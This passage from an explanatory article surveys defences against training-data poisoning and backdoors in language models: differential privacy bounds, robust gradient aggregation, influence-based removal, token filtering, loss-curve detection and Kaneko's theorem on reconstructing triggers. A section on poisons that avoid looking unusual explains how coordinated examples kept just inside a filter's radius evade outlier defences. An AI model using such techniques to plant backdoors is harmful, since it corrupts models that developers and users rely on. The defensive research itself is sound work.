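P_k ≤ e^(kε) × P₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. The table uses ε = 2 and δ = 0.00000000011, the values for a real language model discussed below.

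| Poisoned examples | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

For 250 examples, the factor e^(kε) is e^500, a number with more than 200 digits. With 13 or more examples, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit how likely the behaviour can become, however unlikely it was before.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) derived the same result from the attacker's side in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker tries to reduce a nonnegative quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a target. With δ = 0, k poisoned examples can't reduce the expected value of this quantity below e^(−kε) times its original value. When ε = 2, the attacker needs at least four examples to cut it to a thousandth.

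A much smaller ε would extend the guarantee to more examples. ε would have to be 0.008 to hold 250 of them to a total factor of e². But a smaller ε requires more noise. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) found a conflict between robustness and accuracy even in decision trees, which are far simpler than language models. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 always improved the guarantees and always reduced accuracy on new data.

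An attack may fail even when the guarantee is empty, because the guarantee covers the worst possible attack. The attacks that Ma and colleagues designed against private learners did less damage than the theory allowed. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which DP-SGD worked as a practical defence. Poisoned gradients in those experiments tended to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions. Clipping limited their length, and the noise obscured the difference in direction.

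### What privacy cost a language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-weight model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on a collection of 13 trillion tokens. The privacy guarantee has the ε and δ used in the table, and it covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and each copy of a repeated sequence counts separately. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, so they would fill at least 410 sequences.

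The published settings allow a rough estimate of whether the noise would hide them. Training used 100,000 mini-batches of about 518,000 sequences, enough to show the model each sequence about four times. If every poisoned gradient had the maximum length C and pointed in the same direction, the total push would be

410 × 4 × C ≈ 1,640C

In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C per update. Over 100,000 updates it typically adds up to

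0.614C × √100,000 ≈ 194C

The poison would push about eight times as far as the noise. As with the earlier toy calculation, real poisoned gradients would push less than estimated, but the estimate gives no reason to think that this much noise would reliably stop 250 coordinated documents.

The loss of quality was large.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
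|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of text written by VaultGemma and the non-private Gemma 3. On scientific topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 50.4%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

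Some loss of knowledge is part of the design. If a fact appears in only one sequence, including that sequence in training can make the model at most about 7.4 times as likely to learn the fact. This limit is good for privacy, and when the developers tested about a million training passages, they found none that the model had memorised. But it also applies to useful rare text, such as the only page about a village's dialect. The guarantee doesn't protect against 250 poisoned documents, which are far too many for it to restrict.

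### Replacing the average

Another approach replaces the average of the gradients with a more robust statistic. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines two common choices. The coordinate-wise median is the median of all the gradients, taken separately for each weight. The trimmed mean drops a share β of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), β must be at least as large as the share of bad gradients. In the earlier example, where three machines reported a gradient of 1 and a faulty one reported −23, the median and the trimmed mean (with β = ¼) are both 1.

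These methods work well when honest gradients are alike, but in language data they differ. Among the 1,000 passages about the colour of sand, the mean gradient on the logit of "vermilion" was zero once the word had its true probability of 0.001. The median gradient is 0.001, the value for each of the 999 ordinary passages, so training on the median keeps lowering the logit until the probability is practically zero. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end has the same effect. Using the median of cross-entropy gradients therefore stops the model from predicting rare continuations, much as mean absolute error does, even though the loss is unchanged.

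Most of the theory concerns training spread over many machines, some of them malicious. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the median, the trimmed mean and similar rules depend heavily on the honest machines having similar data. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) calculates what happens when they don't. Suppose the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean can be as large as

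G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)²

where B here is a measure of variety, not the batch size. The breakdown point is then

1 / (2 + B²)

The breakdown point is one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1 and one eleventh when B is 3. Even below the breakdown point, some error remains. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) puts the squared error at roughly the share of bad machines times the squared spread of the honest gradients, and adding more machines doesn't remove it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves that variation in the honest data makes some error unavoidable.

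The 250 poisoned documents would be far below any of these breakdown points, so the main concern is the effect on rare honest text. One remedy is to average the gradients in small groups first, which makes them more alike. But a bad gradient then contaminates its whole group, and *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that groups of two can cut a breakdown point of one half to a quarter. Grouping doesn't necessarily preserve the rare continuation's influence either. If we divide the 1,000 passages into ten groups of 100, nine groups have a mean of 0.001 and one has a mean of −0.009, so the median of the group means is still 0.001.

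Software built around averaging is also a practical obstacle. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a median of group means, but had to process the groups one after another because an efficient version would require low-level changes to that software. Using larger mini-batches isn't a substitute for limiting influence. In tests on a small language model with fixed weights, *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) found that the early advantage of clipped estimates over an ordinary running average was greatest with large mini-batches, but the running average was more accurate in the long run.

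### Estimating influence and removing examples

Developers could also find the examples that do the most harm and train again without them. Retraining once for every example would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. If example z gets slightly more weight in training, a behaviour f changes in proportion to

influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradient of the loss on the example z is ∇L(z). Multiplying it by −H⁻¹, as in Halder and colleagues' formula, gives the shift in the weights, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in behaviour. For a model with a billion weights, the curvature matrix H has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers approximate it.

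In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid using H. For a given model and behaviour, only ∇L(z) in the formula differs between examples. They also assume that most examples help the model, so harmful ones should be a minority with unusual gradients. They calculate every example's gradient, run a standard outlier detector on the gradients, remove the most unusual examples and retrain the model.

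In a test on small images labelled by people, using influence estimates to remove 5% of the training data raised accuracy from 82.3% to as much as 84.2% when about 40% of the labels were wrong. On a set with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 61.4%. Other ways of estimating influence came within about a percentage point of these results.

One toy problem had 250 points, 20 of them mislabelled. Detectors that flagged the points with the largest gradients classified 98% of the points correctly as good or bad, but removing the flagged points lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 87%. Another detector classified only 96% of the points correctly, yet removing the points it flagged raised the model's accuracy to 96%. Presumably it matters which correctly labelled points a detector removes.

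Chhabra and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four text-classification tasks and kept the 70% of examples that looked most useful. Their method did best on three tasks and tied on the fourth. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they also perfectly matched test prompts to the correct category among ten in the training data, but that test measures similarity, not harm. None of these tests involved deliberate poisoning.

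Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, looked for deliberately poisoned examples in data for fine-tuning a small T5 language model. The poisoned examples contained a trigger name and a label falsely changed to "positive". Li reversed the meaning of the test questions and recalculated each training example's influence. A clean example that supported the old answer should now count against the new one. A poisoned example's influence depends on the trigger name, so it should stay about the same.

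With only one way of reversing the questions, the method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned. Combining six ways worked much better. Among 1,000 examples, 3.3% of them poisoned, one rule found 91% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. Another rule found all of them, but a third of the examples it flagged were harmless. Retraining without 50 flagged examples restored the model's answers to those of a clean model.

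In a second experiment, Li poisoned 1% of a set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, then removed the 100 most suspicious problems and retrained the model. The planted phrase disappeared from the model's answers, and accuracy didn't change. But only 15 of the 100 removed problems were poisoned, so about 60 poisoned problems should have remained. The 15 may have had most of the influence, or the remaining 60 or so may have been too few to create a backdoor.

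The method did badly on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The full version needed too much memory to run. A simpler version flagged every poisoned example, but only 5.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, it must have flagged about 85% of all examples.

Li also tried removing the examples with the highest loss, but none of the first 1,000 was poisoned, so loss truncation would have failed here too.

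### Suppressing a known behaviour

Influence estimates can also target a general tendency, such as toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first trained a Pythia model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens, removed the documents with the most influence on toxic text, and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21%.

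They then scored single tokens instead of documents, and subtracted each token's influence on harmless text so that common words such as "the" no longer ranked high. The retrained model also got a penalty for giving the worst 2% of tokens a high probability:

loss = −(sum of log p over the other tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over the selected tokens)

This does change the loss, but the change depends on what the model learns from a token, not on how surprising the token is. The next table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

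| Model | Ordinary training | Filtered with a toxicity detector | IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary → IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.7 → 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.8 → 23.0 |

The larger models lost noticeably more fluency. Coalson and colleagues suspect that these models had too little training data. When they applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

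The main obstacle to using this method on a large scale may be the examples it needs, rather than computing power. A small model can calculate the scores for a larger one, and took 7.5 hours on one chip to score a billion tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 112,000 chip-hours, which a large developer could afford. But the method starts from 10,000 examples of toxic text, which developers can collect, and they have no way to collect similar examples of a backdoor that nobody suspects.

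### Filtering text before training

Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading developers already filter their data in some way. To study how well filtering can work, they tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which models this small would barely learn anyway.

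One study compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. In token filtering, a classifier marks the medical tokens, and training ignores the loss on them. Those tokens either stay in the context or are replaced with a placeholder. Every other token keeps its normal cross-entropy loss.

With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and even a poor classifier could work if the researchers set it to remove more text.

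These results are impressive, but poisoned documents may not share a subject as recognisable as medicine. A filter for garbled text would probably have caught the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Writing a filter for pages that look normal and share only an unknown trigger would be much harder.

### Watching how the model learns each example

Some defences examine the model's response to an example instead of the example itself. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on image classifiers in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*. Activation clustering divides the last layer's activations for all the pictures in a class into two groups and, if the groups are distinct, removes the pictures in the smaller one. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which these activations vary most and removes the 15% of pictures that lie furthest along it.

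When the researchers planted several different backdoors in the same data, the classifiers learned all of them and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean pictures. Each existing defence either missed some of the attacks or badly damaged the classifier. The test is realistic because an attacker who publishes on the web can't stop others from doing the same.

BaDLoss starts with 250 pictures known to be clean. It records the loss on every training example after each pass through the data, then removes the examples whose loss curves differ most from those of the clean pictures. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks only for examples that the model learns unusually fast, while BaDLoss also catches those it learns slowly. One attack's examples showed both patterns, with higher losses than clean pictures for ten passes and lower losses afterwards.

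| Pictures | Average attack success, other defences | With BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 8.0% |
| Traffic signs | 74.8% | 10.3% |
| Imagenette | 41.7% | 19.2% |

The method does not require changing the loss function. But most documents appear too rarely in pretraining to produce much of a curve, and a rare but true document could also have an unusual curve.

### Poison that doesn't look unusual

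An attacker can evade defences that remove outliers by designing poisoned examples that are not outliers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built examples that evaded such defences in simple classification tasks, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues recount in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

Suppose a filter discards every point more than a distance r from the average. Points just inside that distance remain. If they make up a share s of the data and all lie on the same side of the average, they still move it by about s × r. The filter limits the effect of one example, much as clipping does, but the effects of many examples can add up. Poisoned examples that resemble each other may not look isolated, because they form a cluster.

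Draganov and colleagues found a poison for fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including a filter model given an exact description of the attack. In most of these tests the entire data set was poisoned. The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, which is what mattered for the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. Auditing the finished model sometimes revealed a problem, though less often when the behaviour needed a trigger. Testing a suspicious data set by itself isn't reliable either, since the poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues produced German answers only after the team mixed in clean lists.

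### Can a defender always learn the trigger?

Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that an attacker can't use ordinary poisoning to hide a trigger as securely as cryptography hides a secret key.

Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on m examples labelled according to V. The resulting backdoor fails to respond to a fraction e₁ of triggers and wrongly responds to a fraction e₀ of other inputs.

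Suppose a defender has m examples labelled in the same way. The defender can run the same training on them and check whether the new model's backdoor responds to an input x. That check is a detector for V, with an error rate of at most the larger of e₀ and e₁. An attacker can therefore plant V through poisoning only if efficient training can learn it, and in that case a defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used.

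The proof assumes that information about V reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and that these examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness used in training or optimise the training inputs against a secret. The defender must be able to inspect the whole model, know the training procedure and have representative inputs with and without the trigger.

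A more general theorem covers defenders who use a different learning method. The number of examples they need grows roughly as d divided by the error they will accept, where d measures how many different rules their model can represent. Kaneko notes that this limit is too loose to be informative for large language models.

Kaneko tested the main result on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input contained 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under a simple secret rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one hidden position was at least 512. Under a complex rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret multiplier, and whether the input was a trigger depended on the remainder when the sum of the products was divided by 1,024. The defender trained a model to detect triggers. The table gives Qwen2.5's accuracy on new inputs, with chance at 50%.

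| Trigger examples | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Complex rule, attacker | Complex rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

With the complex rule, the attacker's model reached 85% on its training inputs. It had memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

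Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models were 79% to 90% accurate at recognising triggers, and the defenders' were 80% to 88%.

This is good news for defenders, but there is still evidence that poison can pass through filters. A filter has to find the poisoned documents before anyone knows the trigger, whereas Kaneko's defender already has examples of it. A defender who had 250 labelled examples of a trigger would have solved most of the problem before training a detector.

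In one experiment, Kaneko's defender did have to find such examples, using an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten it usually failed even with 10,000. The tool searched for inputs that produced one specific output, which the defender already knew. In practice, developers may learn of that output only by deliberately testing for it or after the backdoor has been used.
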